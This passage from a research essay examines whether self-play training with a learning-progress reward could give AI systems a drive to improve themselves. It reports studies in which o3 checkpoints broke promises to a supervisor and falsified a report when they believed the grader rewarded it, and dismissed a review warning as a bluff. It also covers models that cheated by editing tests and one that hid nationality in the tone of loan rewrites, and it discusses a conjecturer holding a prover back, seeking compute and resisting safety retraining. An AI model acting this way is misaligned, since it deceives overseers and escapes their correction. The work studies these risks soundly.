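Whether a conjecturer comes to aim at the prover's improvement depends largely on whether a model of the prover would help it write better problems, and present designs give it little information to use. SOAR's conjecturer never sees the reference problems. The proposing role in *Absolute Zero* sees only the type of task wanted and a few earlier tasks. Training that role also contributed little. The average score across coding and mathematics was 46.8 when both roles were trained, and 45.4 when the current model was only prompted for tasks and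 the solving role alone was trained. A conjecturer that could read the prover's recent failed proofs would benefit much more from predicting what the prover could learn next.

### What reinforcement learning has done to language models

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for signs that a model aims for reward from its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They couldn't detect this from ordinary behaviour, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so they changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

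Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished by any means. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it needed a certain tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

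The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, versions saved partway through training. They had been trained for capability but had not yet had any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the notable change is that it broke the promise far less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report.

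Other experiments used preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints favored the grader's preference more strongly on average when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The checkpoints differed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the later ones had simply become better at absorbing documents.

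Another experiment used two models that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

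Højmark and colleagues studied only one full training run, mostly with short coding tasks, and their results do not quite meet Turner's definition. When the grader rewards completion, a model seeking reward would act the same way as one trying to do the task. When the grader rewards honesty, a well-behaved model would also keep the promise. The comparison shows that the model's beliefs about the grader influence its choice, but not that it values reward above everything else.

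The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through the same stage of training. The model reasoned more and more about how its task might be scored or monitored, even in a setting where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. It also searched more often for a grading program. Although it had not trained on alignment tests, the share of samples in which it recognised that it was taking one rose from 2% to 20.6%.

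*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong post about the same checkpoints, describes a simpler conflict in which the user asks for one kind of number but a hint in the prompt indicates that the other kind earns the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. When warned that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes still followed the hint, after reasoning its way to the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

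It is harder to say why. A model might want reward for its own sake, or as a way to protect some other goal from further training. In the comments under the post, one of the researchers involved says the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

These findings count against any confident claim that reinforcement learning instils only habits. They also suggest a different goal from the one in premise 2. A conjecturer that had changed as o3 did late in training would be guided by its score. Under a learning-progress reward, it would work to improve the prover only as long as doing so raised its score, and only on what the reference set measured. If it believed the grader had switched to rewarding long statements, it would presumably write long statements.

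The trained conjecturers in the previous section also differ greatly from o3, since they have at most 14 billion parameters and train on a narrow range of tasks. The o3 results make reward-seeking credible in a large conjecturer with extensive, varied training, but they are weak evidence about a small one trained for 200 rounds on writing Lean statements.

### Whose improvement it would be

Premise 2 also leaves open whose ability the system would aim to improve. In *Absolute Zero*, one model with a single set of parameters both proposes and solves tasks, so what it learns by solving tasks also changes the model that proposes the next ones. None of these designs comes closer to rewarding a model for "its own" learning. But the model earns more for proposing tasks that it fails more often, provided it sometimes succeeds, and *Absolute Zero* reports that the reward for one role often fell as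 the reward for the other rose. A model that aimed only to maximize its proposing reward would have some reason to solve its own tasks badly.

In Self-Guided Self-Play, the conjecturer and prover start from the same model, but Bailey and colleagues update them separately, so improving the prover doesn't make the conjecturer better at proving. They note that the two roles could share parameters but did not try this.

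SOAR appears to fall between the two only because its conjecturer and prover begin as identical copies. The conjecturer's reward depends solely on the prover's gains, so if the conjecturer did aim at what its reward measures, it would aim to improve the prover's performance rather than its own.

A system is rewarded for its own improvement only if the reward depends on improvement and the parameters that improve are the ones that chose the problem. The coding version of CompassPlay meets both conditions, though its reward is an estimate of improvement. To aim at its own improvement, the system would also have to represent the improving model as itself, or at least as the model it will become. Sharing parameters does not guarantee this, because a single model could write good exercises for "the student" without representing the student as itself.

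Even with separate parameters, the goal could be harmful, because a conjecturer that aimed to improve another model might still seek more computation for that model. But it would lack the direct interest in its own capability that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

### The "uh-oh moment"

Readers might take one passage from the self-play experiments as direct evidence of a worrying goal. *Absolute Zero* reports "unusual and potentially concerning" reasoning from a version of the system built on Llama-3.1-8B, and prints one example from training step 132. In it, the model plans a ludicrously convoluted Python function whose output is very hard to work out. The stated aim is "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the effort is dedicated to "the brains behind the future".

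The experimenters call this the "uh-oh moment" and recommend oversight and further study. They mention several instances of concerning reasoning but print only this one, without the prompt that produced it. The wording of the printed example closely fits the standard instructions for proposing tasks. Those instructions call for a program that requires deep reasoning, state that a test subject will have to work out the missing input or output, and describe the exercise as an I.Q. test. A model told to stump a test subject may well write about outsmarting people, mixing in some science fiction from its pretraining data.

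One sample shows that the model can produce such a passage. To find out whether the self-play training made it more likely, someone would have to give the same prompt many times to the original Llama model and to checkpoints from before and after step 132, then compare how often such passages appear. To find out whether the passage affected the task, they would also have to remove or rewrite the reasoning before the model produced its program, then compare the results.

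Even if the model meant what it wrote, the passage would poorly support premise 2, because it contains nothing about the model's own learning. An aim of stumping others fits the difficulty reward and the prompt much better than it fits a desire to improve.

Counting such passages would also require careful categories. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a language model to record separately whether another model's reasoning about a request from a self-declared grader mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to comply, or suspects a test. A similar scheme for conjecturers could separate reasoning that mentions the prover's progress from reasoning that picks a problem for the sake of that progress, though the printed passage does neither.

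### Changing the reference set

A more direct test would change the description of the reward in the conjecturer's prompt. Researchers would train a conjecturer with a reward for learning progress measured on number theory, and name that reference set in its prompt throughout. After training, they would change the prompt to state that progress will now be measured on geometry, and collect a new batch of problems. If the conjecturer has learned only which number-theory problems score well, it should keep writing much the same kind of problems, but if it aims at measured progress, it should write problems that help with geometry.

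Any language model may write about geometry when the prompt mentions geometry, so the experimenters would need to give the same two prompts to the model as it was before this training. They should also measure how much the problems help the prover, by training copies of it on each batch and testing them on geometry theorems. Suppose the trained conjecturer's problems raise the prover's geometry score by 1 point under the old prompt and 4 under the new one, while the untrained model's problems raise it by 1 and 2. Switching to the new prompt then raises the gain by 3 points for the trained conjecturer and 1 for the untrained one, so training accounts for the 2-point difference.

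Training might have taught the conjecturer only to obey prompts. To check this, the experimenters could tell it that the designers want geometry problems but the score depends on number theory, and then reverse the two. They could also tell it that the score now depends on the length of the statement. If it aimed at a high score rather than the prover's improvement, it would then start writing long statements. Telling it that its problems will now train an unrelated model would test whether it aims to improve the prover in particular.

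The existing conjecturers would be hard to test this way. The Lean model that Bailey and colleagues started from follows instructions so poorly that, before training, only 51.5% of its attempts at writing a statement came out in a usable format, so it would mean very little if the model ignored the news about geometry. The two reference sets would also have to be very different. Sundaram and colleagues found that exercises written under a reward based on one collection of competition problems also helped with hard problems from collections not used in the reward. With sets that similar, even a conjecturer aiming at progress would have no reason to change its exercises.

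Højmark and colleagues have run a test of this kind on coding style and honesty, though not on a conjecturer. They decided against stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might not believe it or might recognise a test. Instead, they used about 4,600 invented documents for each side of a conflict, none of which showed a model acting on the preferences described. The same method could convince a conjecturer that its reference set had changed from number theory to geometry, without rewarding it for any particular problem. However, they needed many revisions to get reliable results, and models that could state the new fact when asked did not always recall it during a task. If the conjecturer kept writing number theory problems, it might therefore have no goal of the relevant kind, or it might have failed to recall the change.

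## Improvement as an end and improvement as a means

If training does produce a system that aims to improve its own proving ability, then according to Premise 3 that aim carries the hazards usually attributed to self-improvement. But Omohundro and Bostrom attributed those hazards to systems that improve themselves as a means to some other goal, whereas this system would want improvement for its own sake.

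Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes an event's terminal value, its value as an end, from its instrumental value, its value as a means. Terminal value doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, while instrumental value depends on what the event leads to or can be expected to lead to. If training doubles a prover's ability but nobody ever runs the prover again, the training is worthless as a means but keeps whatever value it had as an end.

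### When improvement pays

Imagine a prover that proves 4 theorems an hour. It can spend 2 hours training, during which it proves nothing, and then prove 8 an hour. With 10 hours available, it can prove 40 theorems without training, or train first and prove 64. With 3 hours, training leaves one hour for proving, so it ends up with 8 theorems instead of 12. If it has T hours, the two plans give the same result when

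4T = 8(T − 2)

which makes T = 4. A prover that wants theorems should train if it has more than 4 hours and otherwise start proving.

Now suppose it can train repeatedly, and each 2-hour session doubles its rate again. Over 10 hours, the results are:

| Training sessions | Theorems per hour afterwards | Hours left | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 96 |
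| 3 | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| 4 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| 5 | 128 | 0 | 0 |

A prover that maximizes the number of theorems it proves stops training after three or four sessions. One that maximizes its ability trains for all ten hours and finishes able to prove 128 theorems an hour, but without having proved any. Real training usually brings diminishing returns, so the first prover would stop sooner, while the second would continue until training no longer improved it.

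The example exaggerates the conflict. Provers in self-play loops train on their own attempts, so practising and proving are largely the same activity. The two goals would differ mainly in which theorems the system attempted. A system whose goal was to improve might leave an important theorem unproved if it would learn more from a dull exercise.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for a means can make an agent abandon the end. The agent in their example moves between three states. In the first, it waits with a reward of 0 and has only a small chance ε of leaving at each step. The second is a stepping stone, where it gets a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on. The third is the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the first state.

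If M = 100 and ε = 1/98, a full circuit lasts 100 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the designers also see the stepping stone as a sign of progress and reward it with 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. A circuit now earns 1.05 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5, so the agent stays there for good. Under the original reward, it loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any amount of a means' value into the reward, however small, leads to this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

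The theorem covers only this one example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the goal is valuable but rarely attainable and the means is easy to return to. Mathematics looks somewhat like that, since important theorems are rare and there is always another exercise. The harm they describe is waste, in which a prover practises forever and never proves what its developers wanted. It doesn't involve the prover seizing anyone's computers.

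A system can also come to treat a means as an end when nobody rewards the means. Salib recounts an experiment with a game-playing agent that was rewarded for opening chests and used up a key on each one. Chests outnumbered keys throughout training. When the researchers later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, a prover rewarded only for proving theorems might come to seek improvement even after improving no longer helped it prove them. But the agent may only have had a habit of picking up keys, so the experiment doesn't show that it valued them.

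### A drive to improve without a reward for improving

Xiang and Gershman (2025), in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, propose that people try to get better at things because they plan ahead and include their own competence in the plan. An alternative explanation is that improvement is rewarding in itself. Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The states usually describe only the world outside the agent, but Xiang and Gershman add the agent's competence c and call the result a reflective Markov decision process.

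At each step the agent chooses a task of difficulty d and an effort e between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = d × P(success) − αe

where α is the cost of effort. The chance of success rises with c × e, the agent's output, and is 50% when the output equals the difficulty. Competence then changes to

c′ = c + βe × exp(−(c − d)² / 2σ²)

where β sets how much effort teaches and σ how closely a task must match the agent's level to teach anything. With their values of β = 2 and σ = 1, full effort on a perfectly matched task adds 2 to competence. A task one unit too hard or too easy adds about 1.2, and one three units off adds about 0.02.

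The reward has no term for improvement. The agent still works to improve, because harder tasks pay more and it counts future rewards, at a discount of 10% per step. Xiang and Gershman compared this planner with three alternatives. One agent ignored future rewards, and another believed that its competence could not change. The third received a reward for improvement, with the formula

reward = w × (c′ − c) + (1 − w) × (d × P(success) − αe)

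where w, the weight on improvement, was 0.5.

Xiang and Gershman ran simulations of 50 steps, starting from a competence of 10 out of 100, and checked the results against published studies of learning. In one of these studies, students learned more when their tasks followed their own level than when they followed somebody else's sequence. The planner and the agent rewarded for improvement both reproduced the patterns in these studies, and the other two did not. Xiang and Gershman compared only the general shape of the results and ran no new experiment on people. Still, the simulations show that an agent rewarded for improvement can behave very much like one without that reward.

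The planner and the agent rewarded for improvement behaved differently when more competence stopped bringing more reward. In another simulation, every task of difficulty 15 or above gave a reward of 100 and easier tasks gave nothing. The planner improved until it could earn the reward and then stopped, while the other agent kept improving. Xiang and Gershman compare the planner with students in a field experiment who attended school less in the month after receiving a one-time award for perfect attendance. When Xiang and Gershman raised the threshold to 50 and made the planner discount the future more heavily, it did not work towards the reward at all.

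The contrast depends partly on their choice to multiply the improvement term by the largest reward available. Without that scaling, the agent rewarded for improvement behaved almost exactly like the planner unless improvement was its only goal. A prover that gave a little weight to its own ability and a lot to theorems might therefore be very hard to distinguish from one that gave weight only to theorems. The best evidence would come from cases where improvement no longer helps prove theorems, such as the prover with 3 hours left.

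A prover doesn't need a learning-progress reward to have a drive to improve. A prover rewarded only for theorems could acquire the drive if it predicted that practice would change its competence, could choose to practise, and gave enough weight to later theorems. Without any one of these conditions, the drive would disappear. A system that valued improvement as an end would practise even if it planned only one step ahead.

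### What a system could lose by improving

When a system improves itself to serve another goal, that goal also limits how it improves. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that means come with constraints that ends lack. Someone who needs cocoa powder to bake a cake will avoid breaking the eggs on the way to the shop, because the cake needs those too, but someone who cared only about the cocoa would have no reason to protect them. Similarly, a prover that improves in order to prove theorems has reason to maintain its library of lemmas and leave itself time to prove things, both of which a prover can neglect if improvement is its only goal.

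A commenter on the essay objects that these constraints protect only the system's own purposes and those of others who share them. Wentworth and Lorell say that a chef devoted to a restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope that avoiding interference with the things nearly every goal requires would also protect outsiders, but they present this as a research idea rather than a result. Improvement as a means is therefore safer for other people only to the extent that the purpose it serves gives the system reason to protect them.

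A system that improves itself to serve a further purpose also risks losing that purpose. Salib argues from this risk that systems of roughly human ability would hold off from improving themselves. He argues that the risk would remain even if his two competing paper-clip machines had the same objective, because training can teach a system to value something that only happened to accompany reward. A machine might have learned to value bending metal into clips. If it is retrained and casting turns out to be more efficient, the new version may come to value casting. It would make more clips, but it would use metal that the old version wanted to bend.

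A backup would guard against unwanted changes to a machine's goals only if something other than the changed machine decided when to restore it. Commenters on the Alignment Forum suggested that the machine could change itself in small steps, test each change and keep a backup. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that a system whose goals had changed would have reason to protect its new goals rather than go back to the old ones.

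Many improvements involve no retraining. A prover could run on faster processors or add lemmas to its library without any obvious change in its goals. Salib answers that building better hardware would be a large project that people might notice, and that a large enough speedup could give a system new priorities. The second point is plausible for a system running thousands of times faster, but much less so for one that gets a few extra processors.

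The system may also have no choice about whether it is improved. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, a commenter argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, their makers will have them do it. In self-play training, engineers already run every update, and the prover has no way to decline. Salib considers whether AI systems might cooperate to sabotage human research that threatened to replace them, but that would require far more ability than any prover in these experiments has.

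Salib's forecast depends on the order in which systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and making an improved version share their goals. He expects recognising the risk to be the easiest and making an improved version share their goals to be the hardest, so he expects systems to delay improving themselves.

A system that valued ability for its own sake would have much less reason to delay improving itself. If retraining doubled its proving ability but changed what it valued, it would still have gained the ability it wanted. The caution Salib describes would return in two cases. If the system valued all the gains still to come, it would not want a successor that lost interest in improving. If it valued only its own ability, it would gain nothing by building a separate, better prover. Salib expects systems usually to have goals about themselves,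 because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself. SOAR's conjecturer would be an exception, since its reward comes from another model's gains.

The lack of a further purpose also removes one of the classic hazards. A system with a further goal has reason to resist retraining by its developers that might change that goal, just as it has reason to avoid creating a successor with different goals. A system that valued only its own ability would have reason to accept any retraining that increased that ability, whatever else changed. It would have reason to resist only retraining that made it less able, such as safety training that lowered its score on its reference set by a few points.

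### What a system would need in order to improve

In the classic argument, a final goal gives the system a reason to improve, which gives it a reason to acquire whatever improvement requires. If improvement is itself the final goal, the first step is unnecessary but the second remains. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the second step formally by dividing the world into regions, some of which don't affect the agent's utility. The agent may still act in those regions to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such an action a "cheap lunch" if the agent eventually recovers the resources it spends, as with solar panels that generate as much energy as it took to build them. For an agent that valued only its own proving ability, idle processors on a shared cluster would be a region that doesn't affect its utility but contains resources it could use.

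How far this goes depends on how ability is defined. The table compares a prover that aims only to prove more theorems in Lean with a system that aims to become more generally capable.

| What the system might seek | If it aims at proving ability in Lean | If it aims at ability in general |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Useful while training still improves its Lean proofs | Useful as long as there is anything left to learn |
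| Continued operation | Useful while it is learning; a pause does little harm if training resumes | Useful whenever new experience might teach it something |
| Influence over its training | Useful for getting better problems and keeping out training that would weaken its proofs | Useful for choosing its text, code and experience too |
| Money, or influence over people | Useful only for obtaining the things above | Also useful as practice, if ability includes dealing with people |

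The first three follow even from the narrow aim. A prover that poses its own problems already has some influence over its training, because its developers gave it that job. The fourth follows less directly, and only for a system that knows computing time costs money and that people decide who gets it.

The exact form of the aim matters too. Suppose a prover's score on a reference set rises from 10% to 16%, falls back to 10%, and rises to 16% again. If losses count against gains, its total improvement is 6 percentage points. If only gains count, the total is 12 points, and the system could increase it by forgetting what it knew and relearning it. A system that valued the score more than the ability it measures would also have reason to prefer easier reference problems.

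A system with a narrow aim can still use far-reaching methods. Minsky imagined a machine that consumed the Earth to build computers for proving a single theorem. To do something similar, a prover would need information about computers and a way to acquire them. A model that has learned only Lean and can only write proofs has neither. More computing time would serve its aim, but it could not detect this or act on it.

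A narrow ability also makes runaway improvement less likely. Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind improvements that make a system better at nearly everything, including finding the next improvement. Getting better at Lean proofs does not obviously help a system obtain processors or design a better training method. A system that aimed at general ability and achieved it would get better at both. But there is no sharp line between narrow and general ability. Practice on coding tasks raised mathematics scores in *Absolute Zero*, so developers who train a large language model for one ability can't assume its other abilities will stay the same.

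### Whether the reward "recreates" the drive

The drive to improve that Omohundro described is a by-product of other goals, and it weakens when improvement stops serving them. Premise 3 therefore should not be summarized as saying that a learning-progress reward recreates that drive. If premise 2 held, the reward would make improvement a goal in itself. The system would then lack the usual reasons to stop improving and most of the reasons to guard against the result. It would still have reason to seek computing time and control over its training, but less reason to protect its other goals from change.

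Developers could avoid making improvement an end in itself by rewarding the conjecturer for something other than learning progress, such as difficulty. Omohundro's drive could still arise, because a capable, far-sighted prover rewarded only for theorems might try to improve, as Xiang and Gershman's planner did, for as long as improving helped it prove more of them.

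## Whether the goal ends with the episode

According to the episode reply, a system might come to aim at improvement, but the aim would not extend far into the future. Training reinforces a choice only through reward that the trainer credits to that choice. Suppose the trainer credits each choice with only the reward from its own episode. A conjecturer that gives up 0.02 of reward today so that the prover will learn faster next week gets nothing back, because the trainer credits next week's reward to next week's choices. Each time it makes such a sacrifice, training makes the next one less likely. This happens even if nobody notices or understands the plan. A system trained only in this way would get no push from training to hoard computation or protect its future updates, since both give up reward now for a later benefit.

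Where a system's goal ends is harder to tell when the reward is for improvement than in chess, where the game has a clear end. Improvement is a change in what the system can do later, so the goal may not fit within one episode.

### How long SOAR's episode lasts

"Episode" can mean whatever unit an engineer finds convenient, such as one conversation or one batch of problems. The relevant meaning here is the "incentivized episode", which is Carlsmith's (2023) term in *Two concepts of an "episode"* for the stretch of time that training directly pressures a model to care about.

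SOAR rewards a conjecturer for a prover's measured gain. The conjecturer receives the same prompt every round and acts only once, when it writes its problems. Its reward comes only after the prover's trial training and test. The incentivized episode therefore runs from the writing of the problems to the end of the test, and it must include the prover's improvement because the reward measures that improvement.

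The conjecturer's reward depends on the prover's ability ten training steps later, so it has an incentive to affect the prover's later ability, and that part of the reply fails. The remaining claim is that this incentive ends after the tenth step. But that limit can be changed. Sundaram and colleagues lengthen the trial training as the prover improves, up to about 20 steps, and a developer with more computing power could use thousands without changing the reward formula. If a run of 200 rounds lasts 48 to 60 hours, a round currently takes roughly a quarter of an hour.

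The end of the episode is an unusually firm boundary because the trainer discards the trained copies, so they can't produce later gains. The exception is promotion, when the trainer keeps an improved copy as the new starting point.

### Leaving easy gains for later

In one run that Sundaram and colleagues describe, the reward climbed between rounds 18 and 27 and triggered a promotion. It then fell, because the problems that had helped the old prover helped the new one less. It climbed again between rounds 80 and 86 and triggered a second promotion. No run had more than four promotions. Conjecturers trained without promotions wrote less useful problems, so developers have a reason to keep promotions.

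A conjecturer that maximized its reward over a whole run would benefit from avoiding promotions. Suppose a set of problems would raise the prover's accuracy by 5 percentage points, after which further gains would be only 0.2 points per round. A conjecturer that writes the whole set at once earns 0.05 and triggers a promotion. It then earns 0.002 in each of the next 19 rounds, for a total of 0.088. A second conjecturer writes problems that teach only a small part of the material, worth 0.009 per round. Because the average never reaches the 0.01 needed for a promotion, the trainer discards the copies every time, and the conjecturer can teach the same part again in the next round. After 20 rounds it has earned 0.18, and the prover has not improved.

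The trick works because SOAR can reward the same gain over and over. If the trainer kept the trained prover after every round, and aₜ stood for its accuracy after round t, the rewards from T rounds would add up to

(a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + … + (a_T − a_{T−1}) = a_T − a₀

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward depends only on the prover's performance at the start and the end. Postponing an easy gain would delay the conjecturer's reward but not change the total.

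SOAR's promotion rule thus creates an incentive to hold the prover back, and that incentive extends beyond the episode. Whether a conjecturer would learn to act on it depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

### Incentives that a learner never discovers

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, supplied terms for this distinction. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A learner that is too small, trained too briefly or unlucky may not pursue a revealed incentive.

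Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news service whose software is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. If the learning algorithm gets no data on how its choices change the audience, the incentive to drive users away is present but hidden. They suspected that a change to the training procedure could reveal the incentive even if the score stayed the same.

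They built two tasks simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its algorithm revealed. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever one of the predictions exceeds 0.5, the other number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting p for a number with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an average squared error of 1 + p². A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the average error now, but removes an error equal to the other number's variance on the next step. A learner that minimizes only its present error should keep predicting 0.

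The second task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Whatever the learner did before, it gains half a point now by defecting and loses a full point on the next step. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the present reward, so a learner that behaves as intended defects, while one that mostly cooperates has learned to give up present reward for later reward.

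Ordinary learning algorithms behaved as intended on both tasks. The experimenters then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts every learner's settings, such as the learning rate. The reward and the inner learning rule stayed the same, but many learners now gave up present reward for later reward. This happened most with large populations and short intervals. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to favor later reward, and the outer loop then copies it.

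Krueger and colleagues traced the result to two mechanisms. One is the outer loop's longer time horizon. It compares learners at the end of an interval, when giving up reward early has had time to bring more reward later. When they replaced the outer loop with one that maximised total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

The other mechanism is a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so its present reward tends to be high, and an algorithm can therefore overestimate the value of cooperating now. To isolate the effect, the experimenters used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The experimenters had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, including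 one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and without those conditions the learner always defected. The experiment shows that a supposedly short-sighted algorithm can fail in this way, but not how often to expect it.

SOAR's training rule appears to block both routes. It scores each group of problems by the group's reward minus the average reward of the other three groups in the same round. Suppose one group produces the full 5-point gain from the earlier example, for a reward of 0.05, and the other three each produce the sliver, for a reward of 0.009. The first group scores 0.05 − 0.009 = 0.041. Each of the others scores 0.009 − (0.05 + 0.009 + 0.009)/3, or about −0.014. Training makes the conjecturer more likely to write problems like the first group's, even though a promotion will then use up the easy gains. Having held back in the past doesn't raise the scores either. If it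 has left the prover with so much to learn that all four rewards are 0.02 higher, the subtraction removes the extra 0.02 from each.

The incentive to hold the prover back is therefore present in SOAR but probably hidden from the conjecturer. This is a deduction from the training rule, and Sundaram and colleagues report no test of it. The long gap between the two promotions in their example run would fit a conjecturer that was holding the prover back. Their explanation, that the conjecturer was searching for problems suited to a better prover, fits the gap equally well and assumes much less.

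### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and rotate the learners through them. A learner that makes a sacrifice moves on before the benefit arrives, and a rival receives it instead. Since population-based training keeps the learners that outperform the others, the sacrifice now counts against the learner that made it.

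On the two simple tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. In the worst remaining case, a population of ten with an interval of one step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative play.

Context swapping failed in a third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Adding context swapping had no significant effect on those changes, and without population-based training it mostly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment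 come to differ, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

A developer could apply the idea to self-play by rotating several conjecturers among several provers. Any easy gains a conjecturer left in one prover would then be available to a competitor. But the provers would also become less alike as each learned from different problems, and a conjecturer that moved between them might teach all of them less well. The method would probably work best early on, while the provers were still similar.

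These experiments used very small learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's whole strategy was a single adjustable number. In the news simulation, population-based training increased the changes in users only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and reduced them among less accurate ones. This gives some reason to expect more trouble from capable systems, so finding no problem in a weak conjecturer would be little evidence about a strong one.

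### Rewarding a forecast or an outcome

Later work approached short-sighted training from the opposite direction, as a deliberate safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each choice on its own reward plus the later rewards in the episode. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion. For step i the two objectives are

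ordinary: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here r is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The approval Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help, made without seeing its consequences. The agent can still learn steps that help much later, but only if the overseer sees their value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it has an incentive to control the present approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will achieve.

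The paper compared the two methods in three environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. This environment is the closest of the three to self-play, because the model writes tests that its own program is graded on.

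In another environment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant favourably and an otherwise identical English one with suspicion, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not catch it. The MONA model made roughly the best decisions possible without using nationality, and its performance stayed the same when the experimenters changed the nationality on an application.

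The last environment was a grid where the agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can score with both blocks if it parks one in front of the camera. Agents that optimised one step at a time with good approval pushed in a single block as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

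The drawback is that a MONA agent will not learn an excellent strategy that its overseer can't recognise as excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose failures seemed limited enough to catch and fix.

In a follow-up experiment that bears directly on provers, they kept the one-step training in the loan task but replaced the overseer's opinion with an outcome. A frozen model, with fixed parameters, made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and the quality of that decision became the approval. The hidden nationality came back because the model being trained learned to convey it through the sentiment of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions reflected it.

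SOAR has much the same structure. The conjecturer makes one choice, a copy of the prover takes over, and the reward depends on the copy's result. Neither paper makes this comparison, which is inferred from the two designs. MONA would reward the conjecturer for problems that an overseer expects to be useful, whereas SOAR rewards it for whatever raises the copy's score, whether or not anyone can see why.

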